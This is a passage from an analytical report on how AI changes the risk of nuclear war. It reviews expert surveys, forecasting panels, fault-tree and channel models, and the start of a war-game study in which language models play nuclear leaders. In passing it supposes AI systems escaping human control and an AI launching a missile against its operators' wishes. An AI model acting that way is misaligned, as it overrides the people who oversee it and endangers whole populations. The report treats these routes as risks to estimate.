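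Comparing these factors understates AI, because a war with Russia is unlikely and AI is already here. If *p* is the chance of the event and *R* the relative risk should it happen, the share of the current risk that would vanish if the event were ruled out is *p*(*R* − 1) ÷ (1 − *p*). The medians give:

| Event before 2030 | Relative risk (experts / superforecasters) | Chance (experts / superforecasters) | Share of current risk (experts / superforecasters) |
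|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 2.3 / 1.9 | 25% / 19% | 43% / 21% |
| Russia fights a NATO member other than the US | 3 / 1.9 | 10% / 5.5% | 22% / 5% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 1.5 / 1.2 | 25% / 30% | 17% / 9% |
| Russia fights the US | 3.1 / 2.8 | 5% / 1.8% | 11% / 3% |
| India fights Pakistan | 1.4 / 1 | 20% / 6.5% | 10% / 0% |
| High-risk AI in the NC3 of five powers (floor) | – | – | 20% / 7% |

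On the face of it, experts see AI in NC3 as about as important as a war between Russia and one of the smaller NATO members, and less than half as important as an invasion of Taiwan. Superforecasters rank it just below Iran getting a nuclear bomb. With the lower floors, AI's importance falls to about that of a war between India and Pakistan for experts, and of a war between Russia and the United States for superforecasters.

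The comparison is only approximate. The Taiwan figures come from 36 experts and 11 superforecasters, because participants answered questions on only some of the rivalries. The shares for events are not purely causal, since someone who learned that China had invaded Taiwan would also learn that deterrence was weaker than it looked. These shares also cover only events before 2030, while the AI policy would apply until 2045. The rows overlap, because the same war can count towards both the share for the invasion and the share for AI.

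The AI figure also depends on unstated assumptions about technology, because Williams and colleagues neither told participants how capable AI would be by 2045 nor asked what they expected. An expert who expected slightly improved 2024 software and one who expected machines better than any general staff could both have answered 0.8.

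## Panels that estimate AI's share of all catastrophic risk

Williams and colleagues left the future technology undefined. The Forecasting Research Institute has since described it in a survey, but one about catastrophe in general. In May and June 2026 the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely a global catastrophe would be if AI progressed slowly and if it progressed rapidly. The answers give AI's share of all catastrophic risk, which could be very different from its share of nuclear risk.

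### The slow and rapid scenarios

The survey was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute began in June 2025. The first three waves covered AI progress, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI. In the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers promised to add some questions about risk later. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with about nine hours on the two nuclear surveys of 2024. If Wave 9 took a similar amount of time to the early surveys, experts made its forecasts much more quickly than the nuclear ones.

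By 2030, AI is still only an assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but at least equals the best humans in the rapid one. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe:

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
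| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the factor is more than 12, but from a tiny base. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would happen and lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. With nuclear war, the smaller disaster might be a limited exchange, and leaders might not be able to keep it from escalating in time to learn from it.

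The institute also asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, which the median expert put at 15 per cent by 2100 under rapid progress. The median of the experts' individual figures for AI's share of that risk was 67 per cent under rapid progress and roughly 30 per cent under slow progress.

### Would a nuclear war count?

None of the questions in the institute's summary mentions nuclear weapons, so it matters what respondents counted as an AI catastrophe. The summary introduces the outcome as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", but calls it "AI-related" when it gives the results.

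A war that began because an AI system took control of missiles would be both AI-related and directly caused by AI. If AI warning software falsely reported an attack and a president ordered a launch, the war would be AI-related and would meet the 2022 tournament's but-for test, but a respondent could reasonably say that the president caused it directly.

Longer chains of causes are harder to classify. In the same survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Four of those eight have nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and India. If AI-assisted censorship kept a reckless government in power in one of them, and that government later started a nuclear war, AI would have helped cause the war. But few respondents would say it did so directly.

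Some experts doubted that any future catastrophe could be free of AI, but the median expert probably estimated something closer to the share of risk that AI causes than the share in which it is merely involved. Under rapid progress, AI can do almost any job from 2030 onwards, and it is hard to picture a nuclear war in 2070 in which no officer, sensor or diplomat relied on it. If the median expert had counted every catastrophe with AI somewhere in the causal chain, the AI-related share in that scenario should be close to 100 per cent. Yet the median expert assigned a third of the risk to catastrophes that are not AI-related. Under slow progress, in which armed forces would presumably still use AI widely, that portion was about 70 per cent. Experts who gave the highest AI-related shares may have been estimating how often AI would be involved.

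### What remains for other causes

AI's share could rise because AI adds new catastrophes or because it displaces other causes. Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves the risk from other causes, which would fall if AI were displacing them. The institute's summary gives the total only for rapid progress, but if the 2 per cent AI risk under slow progress is about 30 per cent of the total, that total is about 6.7 per cent.

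| Median expert, by 2100 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe | 2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | about 6.7% (inferred) | 15% |
| Catastrophe that is not AI-related | about 4.7% | 5% |
| AI's share of the total | roughly 30% | 67% |

The risk from other causes barely changes. The calculation is rough because it treats medians as if they came from one person and because "roughly 30 per cent" is imprecise. A share of 25 per cent would leave 6 points for other causes under slow progress, and a share of 35 per cent would leave 3.7 points.

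The estimated risk from other causes does not visibly shrink as AI improves. It should shrink if experts had mostly relabelled existing dangers, counting a war that would have happened anyway as "AI-related" once AI was present, or if they expected advanced AI to prevent many disasters, for example by stopping pandemics or catching false alarms. Both effects could still exist if rapid progress also increased dangers that respondents did not class as AI-related, such as the reckless government above. The survey was also mainly about harms, and the institute planned to cover benefits in the next wave, so respondents had little reason to dwell on disasters that AI might avert.

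The two totals also give something close to a net share. Moving from slow to rapid AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe from about 6.7 to 15 per cent. That increase is about 56 per cent of the risk under rapid progress, or between 47 and 62 per cent with the alternative figures above. These shares cover catastrophes of every kind.

### From all catastrophes to nuclear war

AI's share of nuclear risk equals its share of all catastrophic risk only if nuclear wars make up the same proportion of AI-related catastrophes as of other catastrophes. The proportion is probably smaller for AI-related catastrophes. Without AI, few things could kill a tenth of humanity within five years, and nuclear war is one of the most likely. AI could cause that many deaths in more ways, including through engineered pathogens and systems that escape human control.

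In 2022 the superforecasters' medians put nuclear catastrophe at 4 points out of the roughly 7 that remained after subtracting AI. Suppose, in line with this, that nuclear war accounts for half of the catastrophes that are not AI-related. AI's share of nuclear risk by 2100 then depends on how many of the AI-related catastrophes are nuclear wars:

| Nuclear wars as a proportion of AI-related catastrophes | AI's share of nuclear risk, slow progress | AI's share of nuclear risk, rapid progress |
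|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 29% |
| 25% | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 67% |

An expert who attributes two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI could therefore consistently hold any of the views in the last column. These shares also leave out nuclear wars that AI prevents. In the 10 per cent row, the total risk of nuclear catastrophe rises from about 2.5 per cent under slow progress to 3.5 per cent under rapid progress, a much smaller proportional rise than the fivefold one in the risk of AI-related catastrophe.

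Wave 9 offers no way to choose between the rows. Its experts were AI specialists, who may know little about nuclear forces. An earlier wave covered security and geopolitics, so a question about nuclear catastrophe under each scenario would fit the series well.

Wave 9's questions about smaller disasters came closer to military matters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70 per cent and the public's was 35 per cent. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplied together, the experts' medians imply a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035.

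Respondents most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems ranked next, ahead of transport accidents. The forecast is very weak evidence about nuclear use, because one mistaken drone strike on a crowded building would pass the threshold, as would a nuclear explosion in a city.

### A category that includes nuclear weapons

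*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does mention nuclear weapons, but in a category with much else. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

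The experts considered 24 risks from AI but estimated severity only for those they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Eighty-four claimed expertise in "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers the use of AI to build cyber weapons, to create or improve other weapons (including nuclear ones), and to cause mass harm with weapons. On average, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 21 per cent if governments and companies added no new safeguards (95 per cent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5) and at 12 per cent with cost-effective safeguards.

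The 21 per cent covers any outcome that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so it is not a forecast of nuclear war. Cybercrime alone could cost that much. The Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion, though AI plays a part in only some of these crimes. One participant in the Delphi study argued that cyberattacks involving AI had already passed the threshold. The reasons that Saeri and colleagues publish for this category are about hacking, not nuclear war.

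As a rough check, the median forecast of the nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 implies a chance of about 1.25 per cent over five years that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people, whether or not AI is involved. The Delphi study uses a death threshold ten times lower and reports averages rather than medians, so a few very high answers can raise its figures. Even so, most of the 21 per cent must come from something other than nuclear war.

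Many of the nuclear wars that AI might cause would fall outside this category, which Saeri and colleagues reserve for cases where people deliberately use AI as a weapon or to make one. A war that followed a false alarm from AI software would fit better under "lack of capability or robustness", or under "overreliance and unsafe use" if officers trusted the software too much. A war that followed a forged order would come under disinformation, and one that grew out of an AI arms race would come under "competitive dynamics". One expert wrote, about robustness, that catastrophe was possible if fragile AI became part of defence systems with no fallback.

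Adding the categories together would not give a figure for nuclear war either, because each includes many other harms and a single disaster could fall under several of them. Saeri and colleagues caution that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not estimate the chance of at least one happening.

### Surveys that measure concern or expectation

Some surveys of security specialists ask about nuclear weapons but do not produce probabilities of an AI-caused war. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 111 national security experts about AI in military, cyber, intelligence and other uses. The summary, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, mentions strong agreement about intelligence uses and fears about integrating AI with nuclear forces. The strength of these fears does not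 show how likely the experts think nuclear war is, because someone can fear a one-in-a-thousand chance as much as a one-in-ten chance.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed nearly 450 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025 about what they expected the world to look like in ten years. The futures they pointed to, presented in *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), include more countries with nuclear weapons, a conflict over Taiwan that threatens to become a world war, and AI that matches or surpasses human abilities.

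These expectations could all be correct without AI having any effect on war. Comparing individual answers could show whether the people who expect human-level AI also expect a world war. But even a strong association would not mean that they think one causes the other, because someone who expects upheaval in general would say yes to both. To learn how much people think AI changes the risk, the organisers would have to ask each person how likely a world war is with human-level AI and without it.

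In the NLP Community Metasurvey, a 2022 survey of researchers who work on software for human language, 36 per cent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Press reports presented this as a forecast of nuclear war. But the statement used nuclear war only as a measure of severity, so an engineered pandemic that killed as many people would also count.

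The 36 per cent is also the share of researchers who agreed that the catastrophe was plausible, not a probability. A researcher could agree while giving it a 1 per cent chance. If everyone who agreed gave it that chance and everyone else gave it none, the average probability would be 0.36 per cent, and nuclear war would account for at most part of that.

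## Models that divide nuclear war risk into channels

A channel model separates the judgments that a survey respondent has to combine when estimating AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war: how a war might start, how likely each kind of start is, and how AI changes that likelihood. The modeller lists the routes to nuclear war, gives each a hazard rate, multiplies each rate by a factor for AI's effect, and adds up the results. Comparing this total with the sum of the original rates gives AI's net share of the risk.

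The simplest list has three routes, which are deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use:

risk with AI = (deliberate rate × its multiplier) + (inadvertent rate × its multiplier) + (accidental rate × its multiplier)

Each multiplier is a relative risk, so 1.5 means AI raises the rate by half and 0.7 means it cuts the rate by 30%. One multiplier can combine AI's effects through several channels. If AI in early warning prevents a tenth of inadvertent wars (0.9), forged messages add a fifth (1.2), and faster conventional war adds two-fifths (1.4), multiplying the three gives 1.51 and adding up the changes gives 1.5. The choice of method matters much more when the effects are large. Two channels that each triple the risk give a multiplier of 5 if they start separate wars, but 9 if they reinforce each other, for instance because a forged message makes a false alarm more believable.

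### False alarms between the United States and Russia

The most detailed published estimates cover a single channel, missile launches caused by false alarms. Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate the yearly probability of such a launch by the United States or Russia. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a fault tree as a technique for tracing an undesired event back to its root causes.

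Their tree has four branches. The alarm can be of the usual kind, such as a computer fault, or it can come from a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like the other country's work, and either can happen in a crisis or in calm. Along each branch every step has to happen, so the modellers multiply: the yearly number of alarms, times the chance that an alarm reaches the country's leader, times the chance that the leader then launches. Any one branch is enough to start a war, so they add the four results together. These are the main inputs:

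| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis as the only clear case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The same crisis |
| Alarms that prompt a first conference | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Alarms that prompt a second conference | 0 or 2 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
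| Chance that a leader launches | A wide range | The absence of any launch so far |

A simulation drew random values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the risk each time. The median was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean 2 per cent, with 90 per cent of results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

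About half of the average risk therefore comes from crises, although by these inputs the two countries would spend less than 0.2 per cent of the time in one. Dividing the crisis risk by the frequency of crises gives roughly one launch on a false alarm for every three crises. That seems high, probably because of how the model handles events that have never happened. It starts by treating every probability of launch from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and lowers the estimate for each serious alarm that passed without a launch. After *n* such alarms, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm that had made a leader consider an immediate nuclear response, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, so the average is one in three.

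They acknowledge that this method is better at producing a range than a best estimate. The historical record provides little check on the results because, by their calculation, 37 years without such a war rule out only average risks above 8 per cent a year.

The model does not include AI, but AI could change several of its inputs. One is the chance that officers have not resolved an alarm when time runs out, which the model sets at e^(−*w* ÷ *y*), where *w* is the time leaders have to decide and *y* is the average time it takes to resolve an alarm. For example, if leaders have eight minutes and an alarm takes two minutes to resolve on average, 1.8 per cent of alarms outlast the deadline. If software halved the time needed to resolve an alarm, only 0.03 per cent would. If faster weapons halved the time to decide, 13.5 per cent would. A plausible change in speed could therefore raise or lower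 this part of the risk by a factor of seven or more.

In the model, a policy that doesn't involve AI also lowers the risk by giving leaders longer to decide. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. Halving the number of false alarms would reduce the modelled risk by less than half, because fewer past alarms would also mean less evidence that officers dismiss them.

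### A list of every route

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover all the ways in which one state might attack another with nuclear weapons. They divide these into two groups. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and chooses to strike first. In the other, it wrongly believes that an attack has begun. The total rate is

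rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

In the six scenarios of the first group, a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting escalates to nuclear war, either intentionally or unintentionally. The second group has eight scenarios. Four begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: an unauthorised one, one by terrorists with a home-made bomb, an accidental one on a state's own soil, or an accidental one on another state's soil. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket launch, human error or a technical fault.

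Baum and colleagues give no probabilities for any of their 14 scenarios, because they thought that doing so would "require considerable guesswork" and probably produce badly wrong figures. They collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, the Cuban missile crisis and Petrov's false alarm, for use in later estimates. Estimating a probability from an incident requires judging how close it came to nuclear war, and historians disagree about that. Some believe that many of the incidents came very close, and others that none has since 1945. Counting past nuclear wars does not work either. One in 72 years suggests a rate of 1.4 per cent a year, but in 1945 only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate with one.

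They also describe an earlier model by Hellman that does include numbers, for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman estimated 0.06 triggering events a year, a one-in-three chance that such an event becomes a crisis, a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10 to 50 per cent chance that this leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a probability of full-scale war of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. The upper end is 25 times the lower because of the ranges for the last two steps, neither of which has ever happened.

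### Ratings of AI's effect in words

Most writers who compare AI's effects across different technologies use words rather than numbers. The widest comparison is a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities by Aird and Aldred, in *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*. Aird made the notes in 2021, the two finished a rough draft in 2022, and they published it in 2023. They graded 17 developments from low to high on three scales. "Importance" is how much a development would affect the odds and consequences of nuclear conflict if it happened. "Likelihood/closeness" is how probable and how near it is. "Steerability" is how far well-meaning outsiders, especially people in the effective altruism movement, could influence it. These are the grades for developments in which AI plays a part:

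| Development | Importance | Likelihood/closeness | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI capabilities | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium |
| Cyberattack or cyber defence | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium |
| Better detection of launchers and other weapon platforms | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium/low |
| AI-assisted design or production of weapons | Medium/high | Medium/low | Medium |
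| Autonomous weapons | Medium | Medium/high | Medium |
| More AI in NC3 | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Only one of the 17 developments, a hypothetical technology for building objects atom by atom, received a "high" importance rating. AI in NC3, the focus of most workshops and government pledges, ranked below tracking launchers and cyberattacks. By contrast, the median participant in the 2024 survey would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to find, but thought restricting AI in NC3 would help considerably.

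These grades cannot serve as multipliers. Importance combines the chance of a war with its severity, so a technology that made wars deadlier but no more frequent could get a high grade. Aird and Aldred also set out to list ways technology might raise the risk and mostly left out ways it might lower it. They describe the grades as "very quick, rough guesses".

In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper for NTI, Hruby and Miller considered benefits as well as risks. They rated AI that makes communications more reliable or supports decisions as relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, and automated retaliation and fully autonomous nuclear weapons as highly risky. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, by contrast, worried about decision support more than most other uses. The dates may explain part of the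 disagreement, since in 2021 few people would have pictured decision support as a language model that writes recommendations.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) comes closer to a channel model. It breaks down how smaller wars could draw in great powers into four factors: how often such wars happen, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the situation fail. The paper judges that AI may raise the second and third factors and make de-escalation harder, and that this route is "somewhat likely" to increase the risk of great-power war. It stresses that such judgments concern the direction of the change, not its size.

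When a model multiplies several factors, small increases in each can combine into a large increase in risk. If AI raised each of the four factors by a fifth, the risk from this route would roughly double, because 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07. Someone who thinks each step is only slightly more likely may not notice that their estimates imply so large an effect.

### Numbers for AI

No published model appears to quantify how much AI changes the probability of nuclear war. More broadly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that analyses of AI catastrophe usually express uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

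The closest quantitative model covers the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) compare a state's ability to hide a weapons programme with others' ability to detect it. They assume a 5 per cent chance each year that some state secretly attempts a programme, and let that rate rise up to fourfold if AI gives the hiding side a clear lead. The probability of at least one undetected programme over ten years is 16 per cent if AI progress levels off, 30 per cent if it continues steadily and 76 per cent if capabilities double every seven months. Relative to the scenario in which progress levels off, AI's net share of the risk is 47 per cent under steady progress and 79 per cent under the seven-month doubling.

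Much of the 76 per cent figure comes from the multiplier. If very fast progress made hiding easier but tempted no extra states to try, the probability would be 33 per cent. Allison and Herzog say that they chose a multiplier they found plausible, with no precedent to base it on, and that their model is meant to structure analysis, not to make predictions.

For nuclear command systems, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a method without filling in the numbers. They would borrow event trees from the regulation of nuclear power plants. An event tree runs forwards from one fault, such as an AI system that reports missiles that do not exist. The analyst estimates the chance that backup systems fail to correct the data, then the chance that operators fail to check it, and so on until the fault is stopped or a launch follows. The United States and China would agree on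 a ceiling for the total, for instance one accidental launch in 10 million years, and change any system that exceeded it. (Saltini and Pan's "accidental" covers launches on false information, which are inadvertent use in the terms above.)

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk of a launch on a false alarm, without any AI, is about 90,000 times that ceiling. Either their model greatly overstates the risk or today's systems fall far short of a standard that governments might adopt for AI. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to measure the risk with confidence.

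### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative, and its inputs are not published estimates of AI's effect. It assumes a total risk of 0.24 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 21 years. This matches the median expert forecast in the 2024 survey for a nuclear catastrophe that causes more than 10 million deaths by 2045. Deliberate use accounts for 0.15 percentage points of the annual risk, inadvertent use for 0.08 and accidental use for 0.01.

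| Route | Rate without AI | Multiplier | Rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0.15% | 1.3 | 0.195% |
| Inadvertent | 0.08% | 1.5 | 0.12% |
| Accidental | 0.01% | 1.1 | 0.011% |
| Total | 0.24% | | 0.326% |

AI adds 0.086 points, so its net share is 0.086 ÷ 0.326, or 26 per cent. Deliberate use has a smaller multiplier than inadvertent use but starts from a higher rate, so it contributes slightly more of the increase (0.045 points against 0.04).

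The multiplier for inadvertent use could also be below 1 if AI in early warning mainly gives leaders the extra time that Messmer describes. With a multiplier of 0.7, the inadvertent rate falls to 0.056 per cent, the total is 0.262 per cent, and AI's net share is 8 per cent. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) adds that well-designed AI could strengthen deterrence by making second-strike forces more resilient, which would reduce deliberate use too. With multipliers of 0.9 for deliberate and 0.7 for inadvertent use, the total is 0.202 per cent and the net share is −19 per cent.

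The experts who gave 5 per cent were forecasting the real world, which has AI in it, so the starting total of 0.24 per cent should be the total with AI, not without it. Correcting this does not change AI's share. Dividing 0.24 by 1.358, the ratio of the two totals in the table, gives a risk without AI of about 0.18 per cent, and AI still accounts for 26 per cent of the 0.24. The share depends only on the multipliers and on how the risk divides among the routes, so people who disagree about the chance of nuclear war can still agree about AI's share of it.

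### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one multiplier at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Multiplier that changes | Net share if it is 0.7 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | −2% | 15% | 44% |
| Inadvertent use | 8% | 16% | 34% |
| Accidental use | 25% | 26% | 28% |

The multiplier for deliberate use matters most, because deliberate use makes up most of the starting risk. In this example, a modest effect on leaders' willingness to strike first matters more than false alarms and machines that launch by themselves, which are the subject of much of the public debate. The accidental multiplier has little effect unless it is very large. Even if AI made accidents ten times as likely, the net share would rise only to 42 per cent.

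How the risk divides among the routes is just as uncertain. The 2024 experts' answers on inadvertent detonations implied that these account for about 14 per cent of the risk, compared with a third in the example. Barrett and colleagues' median for inadvertent war between just two countries, 0.9 per cent a year, is almost four times the example's entire starting risk. The two cannot both be right, even allowing for the fact that a launch on a false alarm might kill fewer than 10 million people. The next table keeps the multipliers for deliberate and accidental use at 1.3 and 1.1:

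| Starting rates | Inadvertent share of the starting risk | Net share if AI worsens early warning (1.5) | Net share if AI improves it (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted to the 2024 experts' answers | 14% | 24% | 17% |
| Worked example | 33% | 26% | 8% |
| Inadvertent rate from Barrett and colleagues | 85% | 32% | −27% |

How the risk is divided between the two main routes hardly affects the estimate if AI worsens early warning, because the multipliers for the two routes are similar. If AI improves early warning, the division determines whether AI raises or lowers the overall risk of nuclear war. Two people who agree that AI will improve early warning can therefore disagree about its overall effect solely because one thinks that most nuclear wars would begin by mistake and the other doesn't.

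### Crises raise every rate at once

The example treats the three routes as separate, but a crisis makes all of them more likely. Baum and colleagues point out that high tensions make threats and false alarms more frequent, and make leaders more likely to respond to either with nuclear weapons, so all four terms in their equation rise together. The Cuban missile crisis involved several different scenarios within a few weeks. The United States might have invaded the island, a Soviet submarine crew may have considered using a nuclear torpedo, and American operators mistook a satellite for a missile heading for Florida.

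Adding the average rates remains correct when routes rise and fall together, but the multipliers are easy to get wrong. By Barrett and colleagues' figures, half of the inadvertent risk falls in less than 0.2 per cent of the time. If AI had no effect in calm periods and doubled the danger in crises, the correct multiplier for that risk would be 1.5, although AI would change nothing on more than 99 per cent of days. An expert who thinks about how AI performs on an ordinary day would give a multiplier close to 1.

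AI may also make crises more frequent. Barrett and colleagues omit this effect because they treat the frequency of crises as an input set outside their model. Suppose 80 per cent of the risk on each route arises in crises and AI makes crises a quarter more common. The total risk then rises by a fifth even if AI has no other effect, and AI's net share of the new total is 17 per cent.

A modeller who adds this effect to the worked example might count it twice. An expert who gave 1.3 for deliberate use may already have allowed for AI arms races that lead to more crises. If so, multiplying the total again by 1.2 adds no new information, but it raises the total to 0.391 per cent and the net share from 26 to 39 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues warn that their own pathways have this problem, because the spread of AI capabilities drives several of them. They also note the opposite error, since pathways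 that reinforce one another produce more risk than separate estimates suggest. They do not estimate which error is larger.

A modeller could reduce the double counting by modelling crises explicitly. Experts would first estimate how much AI changes the frequency of crises, and then how much it changes the risk from each route once a crisis has begun. They would have to answer more questions, each about a situation for which there are very few cases.

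Errors in the multipliers are probably linked as well. Suppose military AI is equally likely to turn out reliable or unreliable. If it is reliable, the multipliers are 1 for deliberate use and 0.7 for inadvertent use, and if it is unreliable, they are 1.6 and 2.3. The averages are still 1.3 and 1.5, and the average total is still 0.326 per cent, but the net share is either −11 per cent or 45 per cent rather than the 26 per cent that the averages give. A model that varies each input independently, as Barrett and colleagues' mostly does, would sometimes combine a multiplier from one case with a multiplier from the other, and so understate the probability of the extremes.

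### Routes that the list leaves out

A model of this kind leaves out the risk from any channel it does not list. Allison and Herzog describe one missing from the worked example, in which AI helps more states build nuclear weapons and so creates new pairs of rivals. The 2024 survey allows a rough estimate of its size. The experts gave Iran a 25 per cent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons before 2030, and would have multiplied their forecast of catastrophe by 1.5 if it did. If AI raised that chance to 35 per cent, and if Iran's weapons themselves caused all of the added risk, the total risk would rise by about 4 per cent. The effect would be larger if several states followed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds another channel, in which a state might threaten force to stop attacks by small AI-steered drones and so risk nuclear escalation.

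Some dangers do not fit naturally into any of the 14 scenarios. Baum and colleagues define an unauthorised detonation as one by a party that knows it lacks permission, and it is unclear whether this could describe an AI system that launched a missile against its operators' wishes. The modeller also has to add the risk from any route that exists only with AI, rather than apply a multiplier, because the risk without AI is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. If AI systems acting on their own brought a new risk of 0.02 per cent a year, the total in the worked example would be 0.346 per cent and AI's net share would be 31 per cent.

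A list of channels drawn up from accounts of danger will probably also miss ways AI might reduce the risk, such as improving verification of arms control agreements or helping diplomats communicate. A longer list therefore does not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of the total risk.

### The objection that the multipliers are guesses

Nobody has observed how AI changes the frequency of nuclear war, so every multiplier above is a guess. A result calculated from these guesses, such as 26 per cent, looks more precise than it is. Experts might do better if asked for the total directly, because they could then allow for connections between channels that a simple model ignores. Modellers may also get agreement on small questions while hiding the real disagreement in the structure they chose.

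The sceptic is right that the model does not provide evidence about AI, but it does show which beliefs lead to which conclusions. Someone who thinks AI accounts for a quarter of the risk and someone who puts it at 8 per cent may find that they disagree only about early warning, which they can then discuss with engineers. With the other multipliers as in the worked example, AI would have to prevent 57 per cent of inadvertent wars for its benefits to cancel its harms, so anyone who believes that the effects balance has to believe in an improvement of about that size or in some benefit to deterrence.

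The same arithmetic can be used to test experts' direct estimates. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that restricting high-risk AI in NC3 would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a fifth. If the policy removed all of AI's effect on inadvertent use and nothing else, a cut of a fifth would require an inadvertent multiplier of about 1.9 with the example's other inputs, meaning that AI nearly doubles the number of wars begun by mistake. The more defensible reduction of about 10 per cent would require a multiplier of about 1.4. Experts could say whether they believe either multiplier, and those who believe neither would have a reason to revise their answer about the policy.

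Explicit formulas also let outsiders find mistakes that they could not find in a purely qualitative judgement. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum chance of detecting a secret weapons programme from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in their fastest scenarios. But their formula makes the risk proportional to one minus that minimum, so the change from 0.90 to 0.85 should reduce the risk by only about 6 per cent.

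Better inputs would improve these models more than a better structure would. Records of recent false alarms would replace data that are more than 40 years old, but the American command that runs the warning system has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI models play out nuclear confrontations, and simulations like these might narrow the range for some multipliers. Any such estimate would need a date, because AI's effect will change as the technology does.

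## War games and experiments as inputs to the models

Replacing a guessed multiplier with a measured one requires comparing how often decision-makers with AI and similar ones without it use nuclear weapons. The multiplier is the ratio of the two rates. It cannot be calculated from the best-known recent study, because AI models made every decision. A smaller experiment makes the comparison, but it had few participants, and most had no relevant expertise.

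### Payne's 21 simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a larger army.

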